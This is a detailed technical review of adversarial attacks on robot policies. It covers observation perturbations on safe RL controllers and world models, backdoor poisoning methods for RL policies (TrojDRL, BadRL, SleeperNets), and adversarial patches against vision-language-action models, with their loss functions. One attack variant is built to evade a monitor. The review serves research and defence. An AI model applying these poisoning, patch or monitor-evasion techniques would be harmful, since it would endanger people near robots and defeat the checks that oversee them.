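An operator who watched only the task reward could miss the effects of an attack. In MetaDrive, the reward was 246.7 under the strongest attack and 256.5 without an attack.

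Random noise is the right comparison, and the attack beat it in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. In one of the exceptions, DroneRun with ε = 0.10, uniform noise alone produced a mean cost of about 129, roughly twice what the attack achieved. Some of these controllers are fragile, so a large cost under attack does not always mean that the attacker's models contributed much.

The attacker can use recordings of a different safe policy for the same task. When the researchers did this, the median cost was 1.03 times what it was with the target's own recordings. Keeping a deployed robot's logs secret therefore offers little protection if someone has published similar logs.

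Retraining the controller helped in some cases. The best version of Zhang and colleagues' penalty on unstable actions cut the cost on CarCircle from 96.8 to 0.8. The penalty also made the policies worse at their tasks, and the reward on DroneRun fell from 1,137 to 553. Training on attacked or noisy observations left the CarCircle cost between 65 and 72.

The bound in this study applies to every coordinate of the observation in its raw units, so an ε of 0.1 permits a change of up to 0.1 to any position, speed or angle. Because the attacker can alter every reading, the experiments do not show how much damage an attacker who controls only the camera could do.

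### Teams of robots and world models

In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) applied the same kind of bound to four simulated robots that share one policy and cross an 8 by 8 grid to separate goals. Each robot sees a 5 by 5 window with three layers marking obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal. The attacker knows the policy's weights and alters every robot's window at every step. Without an attack, 95.8% of robots reached their goals, compared with 2.5% in the worst of 21 attack settings.

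The average over all 21 settings was 73.3%, far above that worst case. A ten-step PGD attack with a larger budget of 0.30 and five random restarts still left 42.5% of robots reaching their goals, possibly because the attacker maximises the chance that each robot changes its preferred action, and a changed action does not always block the team. Retraining with attacked observations and smoothness penalties raised the worst case to 77.5%, with almost no loss of normal performance.

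In this task, the bound is a poor model of the sensor errors, detection noise and reflections that Ahmed uses to justify it. Each cell in the window is either 0 or 1, so falsely detecting a wall changes a cell by 1, five times the budget of 0.20. The budget instead allows fractional values such as 0.20, which the robot's sensors would not produce.

Attackers can also target world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. Developers use them to plan a robot's actions or to evaluate a policy before deployment. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the model's weights and may change each pixel slightly, by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels in the paper's policy-evaluation test. Its "state hallucination" attack searches for an altered image that the model encodes almost as it would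 encode a picture of some other situation, so that the model predicts the future from the wrong starting point.

In the evaluation test, a world model rated two action sequences, one suited to the real situation and one to the false one. On a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, the model rated the right sequence at 18.6 and the wrong one at 6.0. After the attack, the right sequence's rating fell to 2.6 and the wrong one's rose to 11.1. Across three tasks, the attack reversed the ranking in 63% to 90% of samples. Fine-tuning the image encoder on attacked images cut the reversal rate to between 7% and 15%.

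Rathbun and colleagues tested three models for planning, and state hallucination did less damage to the plans of Dino WM, the only one that receives the true state of the environment alongside the image. They attribute the difference to this extra input. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ in other ways, including special training that made Dino WM's predictor more robust. The true state also did not protect Dino WM from a cruder attack that just pushed the encoding away from the correct one. When one input is untouched, an attacker may find it harder to impose a specific false situation but still find it easy to disrupt the robot.

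### Three backdoors developed in simulation

In a separate line of work that began in 2019, researchers planted backdoors during reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues later used three of these methods as baselines on the TurtleBot3, where none exceeded an attack success rate of 57%.

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, presented their method as the first such attack. They stamped a 3 by 3 square of pixels into the corner of the image at regular intervals during training. In the strong version of the attack, they also replaced the policy's action, forcing the target action with a reward of +1 at half of the poisoned steps and a different action with a reward of −1 at the other half. The negative rewards are necessary because a policy that always earned +1 when the square appeared would learn to expect a high reward, without learning to prefer any particular action.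 In the weaker version, they left the policy's action unchanged and set the reward according to that action.

The experiments used six Atari video games and poisoned as few as 20,000 of 80 million training steps (0.025%). With the square in view, the policies chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the policy lost a life after an average of 24 altered frames under the strong attack. A normal policy that saw the same square survived for 723 frames.

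Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *BadRL*, reduced the amount of poisoning by picking the steps where a mistake would hurt most. They score a situation o by

Q\*(o, best action) − Q\*(o, target action),

where Q\* is the total future reward if the policy takes that action and then plays optimally. The attacker poisons a step only if its score ranks near the top of those seen so far. As in TrojDRL, the attacker alters observations and rewards, and in the strong version actions as well. The trigger is no longer a plain square. The attacker tunes it so that learning the backdoor pulls the network's weights in much the same direction as learning the game.

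Cui and colleagues reported that their attack, BadRL, had a 100% success rate on four Atari games after poisoning only 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps. With the same amount of poisoning, roughly a tenth of what its developers had used, TrojDRL reached 99% on Pong but only 16% to 35% on the other three games. Although BadRL is labelled "black-box", the attacker needs a simulator to estimate Q\* and gradients from the policy network to tune the trigger. At run time, the attacker inserts the trigger at the most damaging moments, which isn't possible with a pattern taped to a floor. In Breakout, inserting it in 0.47% of steps cut the score by 85%.

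*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) shows that fixed rewards of +1 and −1 can fail to teach the policy the attacker's target action. Suppose the target action gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, while another action gives −1 but leads to an endless run of triggered steps that each give +1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the other action has a return of 8 and the target action a return of only 1, so the policy learns to choose the other action.

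Their attacker therefore waits until an episode ends, selects steps at random, inserts the trigger and rewrites the rewards using what happened afterwards. In the idealised version, the reward at a triggered step becomes

r′ = 1[action is the target] − γV(next situation).

The bracket equals 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and V is the expected future reward. Once the policy adds the future reward γV back in, the target action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. The attacker also adjusts the reward one step earlier so the poisoning doesn't distort what the policy learns about normal situations. Unlike the strong versions of TrojDRL and BadRL, the method never overrides an action.

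SleeperNets reached a 100% attack success rate in all six simulated environments, which ranged from Atari games to highway merging and Bitcoin trading. TrojDRL scored between 57% and 99.8%, and BadRL between 0.2% and 99.3%. Both were restricted versions without forced actions, and BadRL also lacked a tuned trigger, so the comparison mainly reflects how each method changes rewards.

Two details limit what the 100% means for a robot. First, the researchers generated an episode without the trigger, then added the trigger to every observation and calculated how likely the policy was to choose the target action. The policy's mistakes therefore didn't affect its later observations, as they would in a closed-loop test. Second, the only robotics task of the six is a simulated car with LiDAR and body sensors, and its trigger sets four of the 16 LiDAR signals that detect vases as if vases stood directly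 in front, behind, left and right. The attacker thus controls a kind of sensor that a floor patch doesn't affect.

In the Atari experiments, the screen is the whole observation, so no sensor is left untouched. A policy that learns to associate a square with an action in Breakout does not have to learn this while a second set of readings varies. Later simulation studies still assume free access to the input. *TooBadRL* (2025) optimises when to insert the trigger, which numbers in the observation carry it and what values they take. It reports success rates above 97% on several control tasks, including two simulated walking and hopping robots.

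### What a bystander would have

The table compares the attacker's access in each study with what a person standing near the robot could do without getting into its computer or training process.

| Study | Access granted to the attacker | Would a bystander have it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* | Recordings of safe behaviour, a simulator, and the ability to read and change every input at every step | Perhaps the recordings and simulator, if public; not the live input |
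| Ahmed on path finding | The policy's weights and small changes to every robot's view | The weights only if public; not the changes |
| Rathbun and colleagues on world models | The model's weights and small changes to any pixel | The weights only if public; not pixel-level control |
| Kiourti and colleagues on TrojDRL | Training observations and rewards, optionally actions; a trigger at fixed pixels at run time | Not the training access; could show a printed pattern, but not hold it at the same pixels as the robot moves |
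| Cui and colleagues on BadRL | The same training access, plus a simulator and policy gradients; a trigger inserted at chosen moments | Not the training access or gradients; could time a pattern only crudely |
| Rathbun and colleagues on SleeperNets | Training observations and rewards after each episode; a trigger written into the image or LiDAR data | Not the training access; could perhaps imitate the LiDAR trigger by placing four objects around the robot |

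## Attacks on robot arms through the camera alone

An attacker who can change only a robot arm's camera images leaves the joint readings and the instruction intact. Most experiments on such attacks use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm does household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The tasks in Long take the most steps.

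Attacks on Physical Intelligence's π0 and its successor π0.5 can show whether sensor readings the attacker leaves untouched help a policy resist the attack, because these models read the arm's joint state as well as images from one or more cameras. The original OpenVLA's only sensor is its camera, so attacks on it can't test this.

### Patches that push the action off course

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced three patch objectives that later papers use as standard comparisons. Each arm action is seven numbers: three changes of position, three of rotation, and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and picks one, much as a language model picks its next word.

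The three objectives target the robot's movement because an attack borrowed from image classification would only try to make OpenVLA pick a wrong bin. That bin could be next to the correct one, which would change the movement by only about 0.007, too little to affect most tasks.

The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) maximises the size of the error. For each number i that it attacks, it finds the end of the range farthest from the correct value, y_far, and minimises

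Σ_i (y_soft,i − y_far,i)².

Here y_soft is the average of the bin values, weighted by the probability the model gives each bin. This average changes smoothly as the attacker adjusts the patch, unlike the bin the model picks. If the correct value is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, UADA pulls the prediction toward −1.

The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) considers only the three position numbers and maximises the error in the hand's direction and distance of travel. If y is the correct movement and ŷ the movement under attack, it minimises

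α cos(ŷ, y) + β / ‖ŷ − y‖.

The first term is lowest when the hand moves in exactly the opposite direction, and the second decreases as the two movements get farther apart. The weights α and β set how much each term counts.

The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) maximises the probability of a value the attacker has chosen. In the experiments this value was zero, which for a position number means no movement along the corresponding axis.

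The researchers made patches on the OpenVLA variant trained for Long and tested them on the variants for all four suites, with 500 runs per suite. The robot failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch and in 28.3% with a patch of random noise. When the attacks targeted the three position numbers, UADA and TMA raised the failure rate to 100% and UPA raised it to 89.7%. When TMA was used to block one of the rotations, only 67.6% of runs failed, probably because many tasks don't need that rotation.

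The simple wrong-bin attack also reached 99.5%, so this test gives little reason to prefer the new objectives. The new objectives made a difference when the researchers built the patches from photographs of real robots. On the Object suite, the wrong-bin patch caused 56% of runs to fail, while the UADA patch still caused all of them to fail.

This second test took place in the simulator, although the paper calls it "physical", and only the images used to make the patches were real. *When Robots Obey the Patch* uses the label the same way. Wang and colleagues (2024) ran their actual robot test on a UR10e arm with a fixed webcam, and the UADA patch succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, later tried a UPA patch on a WidowX arm running OpenVLA. The arm put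 a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without the patch and in 5 of 20 with it.

An attacker without access to the robot's own model may be able to develop the patch on a related public model. The method in *When Robots Obey the Patch* optimizes the patch to change the features the image encoder extracts, rather than the final action, because related models tend to share features even when they produce actions differently. A patch developed on one version of OpenVLA cut the success rate of another version, fine-tuned differently, from 98.25% to 5.75%. The best UADA patch reduced it to 41.25%.

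### A patch designed from the first frames of a run

The limited-view attack comes from a different group, whose first author is also called Wang. In Wang and colleagues (2026), the attacker studies the first K frames of a run, then adds one fixed patch for the remaining frames. The attacker chooses the patch's position, then its pattern.

The attacker uses the model's attention to decide where to put the patch. OpenVLA's image encoder divides the picture into a grid of small squares. As the language model processes each word of the instruction, it gives every square a weight that controls how much the square contributes. The attacker takes the last frame they have seen and scores each square by the highest weight it receives from any word. They then put the patch over the 3 by 3 block of squares with the highest total score. The patch measures 42 by 42 pixels, about 3.5% of the image.

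The pattern has two aims. The first is to shift the model's grounding of object names, which is the link between a noun such as "bowl" and the part of the image that shows the bowl. For each noun n and frame t, the attacker computes the attention-weighted centre of the squares linked to the noun, (x, y) without the patch and (x̂, ŷ) with it. The loss is

L_sem = − Σ_t Σ_n [(x̂_{n,t} − x_{n,t})² + (ŷ_{n,t} − y_{n,t})²].

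Minimising it moves the centres as far as possible from where they were.

The second aim is to bend the arm's path. The attacker has recorded the hand's positions over the K frames and considers 100 random directions in which it might go next. For each one, they extend the recorded path in that direction, fit a smooth curve r through the points, and compute its curvature, ‖r′ × r″‖ / ‖r′‖³. Curvature is high where the path turns tightly. A direction that continues the existing motion adds almost none, while one that turns sharply aside adds a lot. The attacker picks the direction d* that increases the maximum curvature most, and uses the loss

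L_traj = − Σ_t cos(m̂_t, d*),

where m̂_t is the direction in which the model would move the hand in frame t with the patch present. This loss is lowest when every predicted movement points along d*. The attacker minimises the sum L_sem + 12 L_traj over the K frames and hopes that the same pattern will keep working on frames they have not seen.

Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 trials per suite and gave UADA, UPA and TMA the same K frames and the same number of optimisation steps. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

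| Suite | Limited-view attack, K = 10 | Limited-view attack, K = 30 | UADA, K = 30 | UPA, K = 30 | TMA, K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 33.4 | 73.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| Object | 83.2 | 90.7 | 63.8 | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| Goal | 47.0 | 72.8 | 59.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| Long | 71.0 | 86.6 | 54.7 | 57.2 | 44.4 |

With only ten frames, the new attack's average falls from 81.0% to 58.7%, and on Spatial it does slightly worse than UPA. Ten frames give the attacker little evidence about where the model will attend or how the arm will move. More frames don't always help. At K = 40, the rate drops by about one point on the three shorter suites because less of the run is left to disrupt. At K = 30, leaving out the grounding loss reduces the average to about 64%, and leaving out the path loss reduces it to 67%. The full attack also achieved 82% to 86% on Hume, a VLA with a different architecture.

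The comparison between attacks is more reliable than the individual percentages. The ASR here counts every failed run, and Wang and colleagues (2024) found that OpenVLA fails 46.3% of Long runs without any patch. Yet the 2026 paper reports an ASR of 12.0% for UADA on Long at K = 10, which would mean the patch made the robot fail much less often. Perhaps the count leaves out runs that would have failed anyway, or the test conditions were easier. The paper's normalised measure doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

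The position of the patch also complicates the comparison. Attention often falls on the objects named in the instruction, so the patch may partly cover the object the robot has to pick up. A test with a plain square in the same place would have shown how much of the damage came from the pattern.

For the physical trials, the researchers ran OpenVLA on a ROKAE xMate arm with an overhead camera. They printed the patch at 18 by 18 centimetres and fixed it to a rigid support, roughly facing the camera. They ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle of ranch dressing into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between two bowls.

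These drops are far too large to be chance, but the trials had no control with a random or plain patch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) suggests that the mere presence of a patch would explain part of the effect, though not most of it. In its tests, where the attacker had no access to the model's internals, an unoptimised patch raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, while optimised patches raised it to between 79% and 86%. The paper also demonstrates a targeted attack on a real Franka arm, which stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed its task when the patch was gone, and stopped again when it came back.

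The attacker still needs access to the model's internals, and Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the attack doesn't work on a fully black-box policy. The attacker also needs the robot's own camera images and the hand's positions for the first K frames.

Timing is another obstacle. Computing the patch takes about 50 seconds on an H100, a high-end data-centre processor, and the simulated patch appears in the next frame. A real attacker would still have to print and mount it. Watching one run and placing the patch for a later run of the same task would be more practical, but the simulations don't test this.

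### Hiding the real arm and suggesting a false one

Some of the patches in Wang and colleagues (2024) came to look like the joints of a robot arm, although this was not part of any objective. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models had learned from too few robots and camera angles. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, propose a more specific explanation. A VLA has to find its own arm in the image before it finds the target and plans a movement from one to the other. If it mistakes a patch for its arm, the plan starts from the wrong place.

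This would also explain why correct joint readings may not help. Suppose the hand is 40 centimetres along a table and a cup is at 60, so the hand should move 20 centimetres to the right. If the model mistakes a patch at 75 centimetres for the hand and measures the gap in the image, it will move the hand 15 centimetres to the left. The joint readings still put the hand at 40 centimetres, and a policy that combined them with the cup's position in the image would move the hand correctly. But, as in the earlier example with three position sensors, a policy doesn't have to learn that method if the sources always agree in its training data.

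VLA-Hijack exploits this in two ways at once. To suppress the real arm, it changes the features that the encoder extracts from the image. With Z the features of the clean image and Z̃ those of the patched one, it minimises

L_suppress = Σ_j W_j cos(Z̃_j, Z_j) / Σ_j W_j,

where j runs over the squares of the image. The weight W_j ranges from 1 to 3 and is highest where the encoder's attention is strongest, which Fu and colleagues take to include the arm.

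To suggest a false arm, a second loss makes the features inside the patch resemble those of a robot arm. It switches between two descriptions of an arm every five steps. One is the model's representations of words such as "robot", "claw" and "end-effector". The other is the average of the features in the part of a clean image that shows the real arm. Using both at once worked less well, apparently because they changed the pixels in conflicting ways.

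Fu and colleagues used the OpenVLA variant for Spatial to make a patch covering 5% of the image, then tested it on that model and 11 others. The failure rate was 100% on the original model and averaged 61.6% on the others, compared with 37.5% for the best version of UADA. When they made the patch from real-world photographs instead, the failure rate averaged 63.7% across all 12 simulated models, compared with 18% to 21% for the earlier attacks.

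These averages combine very different results for different model families. The failure rate was close to 100% on the other OpenVLA variants and averaged 74% on UniVLA, which represents actions differently. On CronusVLA, which uses several frames to predict an action, it averaged only 21%, compared with 8% without an attack. Even if every model has to find the arm in the image, this patch doesn't disrupt that step in all of them.

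Fu and colleagues found support for the idea in a simpler test, in which they pasted an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot arm into the image. The OpenVLA variant for Spatial then failed in 66% of runs, compared with 27% for random noise and 16% for a clean image. The picture had little effect on UniVLA and CronusVLA.

All of these experiments took place in simulation. Fu and colleagues describe the policy as a function of the image and the instruction, with no joint readings. Wang, Xu and Li ran VLA-Hijack against π0, which does read the joint state, and made the patch using only Spatial tasks. They also tried a "phantom" attack that adds a second, natural-looking robot arm to the scene. The table shows π0's task success rate as a percentage of 100 runs per suite.

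| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95 | 95 | 93 | 85 |
| VLA-Hijack patch | 12 | 25 | 40 | 8 |
| Second robot arm in view | 59 | 61 | 36 | 25 |

Correct joint readings did not prevent these failures, but it is less certain that the failures occurred because π0 lost track of its own arm. Wang, Xu and Li found that the VLA-Hijack patch changes features across the whole image, so it may also have disrupted π0's perception of the objects. The second arm is better evidence that π0 lost track of its own arm, because it looks natural and needs no optimised pattern, although it too could interfere with the model in other ways.

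The second arm lowered OpenVLA's success rate even more, to at most 7% on any suite. π0's joint readings may explain some of the difference, but the models also differ in architecture and training. Measuring how much a VLA uses its joint readings tests this more directly.

In another experiment, the researchers added a penalty to UADA for changing the features of the real arm. As they increased the penalty, the attack weakened until it was about as effective as random noise. This fits Fu and colleagues' explanation, but any strict constraint weakens an attack to some extent, and the experiment used only OpenVLA on one suite. The same mismatch between the arm's position computed from its joints and its position inferred from the image features can also help a defender detect these patches.

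### A sticker on the gripper

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked π0 and π0.5 through the robot's wrist camera. Earlier work had found these models fairly robust to simple image attacks, but Tae and Lee argue that those attacks ignored how the models generate actions.

Both models use flow matching. They start from random numbers, A_0, and refine them into a chunk of actions in ten steps. At each step the network computes a velocity v, which gives the direction in which to change the numbers:

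A_{k+1} = A_k + (1/10) v(A_k, o).

The observation o contains the images, the instruction and the joint state. DRIFT looks for the patch that maximises

‖v(A_0, o_p) − v(A_0, o)‖²,

where o_p is the same observation with the patch in the wrist image. The attacker averages this over a pool of 696 wrist-camera images, so that one patch works for many scenes.

The formula covers only the first of the ten steps, because the solver carries an early error through all the later ones. Attacking more steps reduced the attack's success rate against π0 from 99.8% to between 77% and 80%. A change to the patch that increases the error at one step can reduce it at another, so the gradients partly cancel.

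Tae and Lee define attack success as the relative drop in task success, so the attacker gets no credit for tasks that would have failed anyway. Against π0, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the wrist image, achieved 99.8% attack success. A random patch of that size achieved 3.7%, and UADA achieved 13.2%. π0.5 needed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, which achieved 99.3%, while a random patch of that size achieved 6.5%. With the larger patch, the feature-based attack in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) achieved 25.3% against π0 and 1.5% against π0.5.

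The joint state, the instruction and the rest of the image input were intact, so this is strong evidence that a small part of one camera image can override everything else the policy reads. The failures were also consistent. In five runs that Tae and Lee traced, the patched robot closed its gripper after about four control steps, while the unpatched robot waited until about step 46, when it had reached the bowl. The patched arm then kept moving with its gripper shut, and its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres.

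A real sticker might work, because the gripper stays at nearly the same place in the wrist camera's image as the arm moves. The patch would be only 2 to 3 centimetres wide. But Tae and Lee tested it only by pasting it into the image in software. Strong JPEG compression blocked most of the attack on three of the four suites. This suggests that the patch depends on fine detail, and printing and photographing it might also destroy some of that detail.

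The attacker also needs the target model's weights. A patch made for π0 succeeded only 0.4% of the time against π0.5, or 8.9% at the larger size, and a patch made for π0.5 succeeded 24.7% of the time against π0.

### Image edits made in software

DRIFT limits its changes to one small square that an attacker could try to print. Other attacks digitally alter the whole camera image and recompute the changes as the robot moves, which no fixed object in the scene could do.

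In *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked the robot policy π0.5 through the camera alone, using the policy's weights. They changed every pixel by at most 3 of 255 brightness levels each time the robot planned new actions, and the robot almost always failed its task. With changes of at most 1 level, task success fell by 38 percentage points, compared with 17 for an attack that considered only the final action.

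Pan and colleagues use the velocities at every refinement step, whereas DRIFT works best with only those at the first step. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Pan and colleagues combine the velocities with a term for the final action and fit each perturbation to a single moment, while a DRIFT patch has to work in every scene. Their study also covers only one model and a few Spatial tasks.

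Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, are vulnerable to image perturbations that target this process. An attacker with live access to the camera data could use these perturbations to steer a robot as it moves.

Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, attacked world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. Their attacker intercepts the camera data and may change each pixel by about 8 of 255 levels, but leaves the robot's state and the instruction alone. The attacker has no access to the model's weights and instead estimates a gradient from its answers. For a random direction u, the estimate is

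[J(δ + cu) − J(δ − cu)] / (2c) · u,

where δ is the current perturbation, c is a small step, and J measures how far the planned actions have moved from the original ones. The attacker repeats this eight times for each new plan, which takes 17 queries including one on the clean image.

On LIBERO, the attack reduced the success rates of three such models from 96.5% to 43.1%, from 98.1% to 61.5%, and from 98.4% to 66.1%. On RoboTwin, another simulated benchmark, success rates fell by 7 to 18 points.

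Random noise of the same size accounts for much of this damage. It reduced the second and third models to 71.0% and 75.2% on LIBERO, so optimisation lowered each by only about 9 further points. In DRIFT, by contrast, a random patch had almost no effect. The BadWAM results therefore reflect these models' general sensitivity to noise at least as much as the attack itself.

A second version of the attack is also designed to keep the model's predicted future unchanged, so that a monitor checking the prediction would not detect the attack. It was almost as damaging, leaving success rates of 63.0% and 67.0%. But it changed the predicted future only about 7% less than the first version did, so a monitor that could detect the first might well detect the second.

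Li, Yang and Wang don't claim that a physical pattern could produce these perturbations, and for safety reasons they ran no trials on real robots. Their prototype is also slow, taking between about 3 and 31 seconds for each new plan, depending on the number of queries, while the simulated robot waits.

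## Whether policies use the sensors that stay honest

Adversarial patches made π0 and π0.5 fail even though their joint readings stayed correct. An untouched sensor can protect a policy only if it measures something the attacker is falsifying and the policy has learned in training to give it weight when it conflicts with the camera.

### A policy that averages two sensors

A robot drives down a corridor two metres wide. Its camera and its LiDAR each estimate how far it is to the right of the centre line, and the policy steers by a weighted average of the two:

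ŷ = w · y_camera + (1 − w) · y_LiDAR

Suppose the robot is on the centre line, and a patch makes the camera's estimate wrong by one metre while the LiDAR correctly gives 0. If the camera's weight is w = 0.9, the weighted average is 0.9, so the policy steers left as if the robot were 0.9 metres off course. Lowering w to 0.3 reduces the error in the position estimate to 0.3 metres.

Driving left doesn't correct the mistake, because the camera's estimate stays one metre too high wherever the robot goes. The robot settles where the average is zero, which is 0.9 metres left of centre with w = 0.9 and 0.3 metres left with w = 0.3. If the robot is 40 centimetres wide, it has 80 centimetres of room on each side when centred, so it hits the wall in the first case and gets through in the second. The lower weight shrinks the error but doesn't cap it, so an attacker who could shift the camera's estimate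 by three metres would put the robot into the wall even with w = 0.3.

Training on clean data sets w according to ordinary accuracy. If the two sensors have independent errors with standard deviations σ_camera and σ_LiDAR, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

w = σ²_LiDAR / (σ²_camera + σ²_LiDAR).

With typical errors of 5 centimetres for the camera and 15 for the LiDAR, w is 0.9. The formula does not account for how easily someone could tamper with the camera.

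A policy could instead average with w = 0.9 when the two estimates are within half a metre of each other, and otherwise follow the LiDAR alone. The one-metre attack would then have no effect, but a smaller falsification could still push the robot almost 45 centimetres off centre.

Researchers often measure how much a policy uses a sensor by adding noise to that sensor's readings. That test would be misleading here, because a LiDAR error of 5 centimetres moves both the plain average and the version with the fallback by half a centimetre. Yet the camera attack drives the plain average into the wall and leaves the version with the fallback on the centre line.

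### Corrupting an arm's reported position

In *LIBERO-RIG* (October 2026), Cui, Wang and colleagues ran a noise test of this kind on nine VLAs. Their benchmark keeps the LIBERO tasks unchanged and disturbs the simulated robot's hardware in eleven ways, each at five levels of severity, with 500 runs per condition.

One of the eleven disturbances adds random noise to the hand position and orientation that the policy receives. The standard deviation ranges from 2 millimetres and 0.5 degrees to 50 millimetres and 8 degrees. The gripper reading stays correct. The motor controller also uses the correct state, so the arm still carries out each command properly.

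At the middle level (10 millimetres and 2 degrees), the noise had no visible effect. The eight models that ran on all four suites succeeded in 93.1% of runs, compared with 93.2% without noise. The table shows success rates in per cent for six of these models at the harshest noise level, along with their average success over the five levels of another disturbance, which moves the main camera 5 to 50 degrees around the workspace.

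| Model | Reads the arm's state | No disturbance | Harshest state noise | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 96.9 | 96.8 | 74.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 96.6 | 94.7 | 59.0 |
| π0 | Yes | 91.9 | 87.9 | 57.5 |
| X-VLA | Yes | 97.6 | 77.7 | 29.5 |
| MolmoAct | No | 84.5 | 84.5 | 21.5 |
| NORA | No | 83.8 | 83.8 | 11.6 |

State noise does not affect MolmoAct and NORA because their code never passes the state to the network. Like the original OpenVLA, they rely on camera images as their only sensor input, which leaves them fully exposed to a camera attack. A leaderboard for state noise alone would still rank them as the most robust models.

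Some of the small drops may also mean little. LingBot-VA, another model that doesn't read the state, did 2.2 points better with the harshest noise than without it, and Cui and colleagues decline to interpret differences of that size. OpenVLA-OFT's drop was smaller, at 1.9 points.

A more sensitive test compares the first action of each run with and without the noise. The camera images are still the same at that point, so any change in the action must come from the corrupted state. π0.5's first action changed by 0.019, which is no more than its random variation. The first action of OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA that does read the state, changed by 0.006 at the middle noise level and 0.023 at the harshest, or about 2% and 7% of the size of a typical action.

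X-VLA's first action changed by 0.436 at the harshest level. This figure isn't on quite the same scale as those of most other models, because X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, while they output a change in the hand's position. Cui and colleagues attribute the dependence to this form of output, since the model needs the hand's current position to choose a suitable target.

These results are consistent with the attacks on π0.5 through its wrist camera, since correct joint readings can't help much when the policy's actions barely respond to them. But the noise test isn't conclusive. As the corridor example shows, a policy might ignore small errors in the state and still rely on it when the camera image makes no sense.

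Another experiment makes it less likely that OpenVLA-OFT switches to its state readings whenever they clash with the image. A policy that did this would have failed often when Cui and colleagues replaced those readings with random or frozen values, but OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97% of runs on the Spatial suite. When they instead fed 2 centimetres of noise to the motor controller, success fell to 47%. The arm needs accurate joint readings to move properly, but this policy doesn't need them to choose its actions.

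Greater reliance on the state also does not go with greater resistance to camera changes. X-VLA depends on the state most, yet moving the camera hurts it far more than it hurts π0.5. A moved camera is not an attack, and the models differ in training data and design, so the comparison proves little about cause. But it counts against the idea that relying on its joint readings is enough for a policy to withstand a misleading image.

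### Policies that rely too much on joint readings

Giving the state more weight can make a policy worse even when nobody is attacking it. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations. One policy in each pair read only camera images, while the other also read the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

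Across eight simulated tasks, the camera-only policies succeeded in an average of about 73% of runs, and the policies with both inputs in about 63%. On six tasks with physical arms, the camera-only policies succeeded in 76 of 120 runs and the policies with both inputs in 52 of 120. Fine-tuning Octo, a pretrained robot model, with the gripper's state as well as images also lowered its success on all four tasks tested, for example from 95% to 82% on taking apart an assembly.

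To find out when the extra input did harm, Lu and colleagues let a camera-only policy carry out an assembly task and handed control to the policy with the extra input for ten steps. The swap noticeably lowered the success rate when the arm had to locate the base or fit the parts together, but made little difference in the middle of a steady movement.

They trace the problem to the way the network learns. In the simplest version, the policy adds a contribution from the image to a contribution from the state before computing the action. When the gripper closes, only a few pixels change in the image, while one number in the state goes from 1 to 0. The network can therefore reduce its training error faster by relying on the state, and once the error is low, further training does little to improve the image part of the network. The policy learns to follow the usual course of the movement, even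 when the object isn't in its usual place.

Their remedy makes the policy learn more slowly from the state when the movement is changing. A separate network estimates the probability ρ that each moment belongs to such a change, and training multiplies the step for the state part of the policy by λ(1 − ρ), where λ is a constant. This raised average success in simulation to about 81%, and the physical arms succeeded in 99 of 120 trials.

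Lu and colleagues tested no attacks, but their results show that the corridor example only partly applies to robot arms. In the corridor, both sensors measured the same quantity, so giving the camera less weight gave more protection. An arm's joint readings could correct a policy that has mistaken a patch for its own gripper, the error VLA-Hijack is designed to cause. They couldn't correct a policy that has misjudged where the cup is, because they don't measure the cup's position, and lowering the camera's weight wouldn't fix that error either. Lu and colleagues' remedy also makes the policy rely more on the camera when the arm has to find something, which may make a patch more effective at those moments. Nobody appears to have measured whether it does.

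### Different ways of feeding state into the same model

The models in LIBERO-RIG differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why some use the state more than others. Zhao and colleagues removed most of those differences by training versions of π0.5 that varied only in how the state entered the network. They compared five designs with a version that had no state, on 45 short simulated kitchen tasks.

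The version without state succeeded in 54.6% of runs. All five designs did better, but only by 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points. The largest gain, and the only one whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, came from writing the state into the text prompt. π0.5 can therefore do most of what it does under normal conditions without its joint positions as input, which helps explain why training does so little to make it use them.

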